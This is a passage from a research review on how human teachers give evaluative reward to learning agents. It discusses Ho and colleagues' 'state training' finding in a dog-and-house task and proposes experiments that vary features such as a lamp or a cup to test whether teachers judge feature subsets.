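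The researchers call this "state training". It resembles a feature-subset reward, g(type of tile), that ignores the dog's distance from the house. Misunderstanding of the task doesn't explain it well, since 12 of the 17 teachers had mentioned going to the house when they described the task beforehand. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have been teaching an intermediate behaviour first. They also suggest that teachers expect a learner to apply what it learns on one path tile to all the others, which neither of the researchers' models does.

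This result complicates Knox and Stone's tentative conclusion that human reward mostly ranks actions, since nearly half of these participants seem to have judged states. Under the first view, such rewards would also teach the wrong behavior, because the dog could collect endless praise by walking back and forth on the path. But the instructions named the path and the garden, so they practically told participants which feature to judge. Tiles of the same type also looked alike, and nobody tested whether the same participants would ignore a change in the weather.

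Other evidence comes from the object rewards that Thomaz and colleagues studied and from the experiments with language, where people could indicate which part they meant. A teacher with only two buttons may be thinking about one feature or reacting to the scene as a whole.

Researchers usually study these questions separately. Zhang and colleagues formally define evaluative feedback as a response to one decision in one state, and they treat a person's attention as another kind of guidance. Ho, MacGlashan and Knox's teams each compared two or three interpretations at a time, but none compared all five views.

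One way to test for a feature-subset reward is to show a teacher the same slow step with the lamp on and with it off, mixed in with exact repeats. Suppose she changes her response on 10 per cent of the exact repeats. The lamp probably doesn't matter to her if she also changes it on about 10 per cent of the pairs that differ only in the lamp, but it probably does if she changes it on 40 per cent of them. The researchers would have to repeat the test beside the table and away from it, with a full cup and an empty one, because some features may matter only in combination with others.

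The same session could test the other views. Researchers could vary the robot's history, as in the study with the three kinds of dog, and include loops in some routes. The robot could also pause before only some steps, to separate late judgements from guidance about what comes next. The researchers could then build a model of the teacher from each view, fit it to half of her presses and silences, and compare how well the models predict the other half. They could also fit combinations, such as a judgement of one feature relative to the robot's usual behaviour, since a teacher may follow more than one view.
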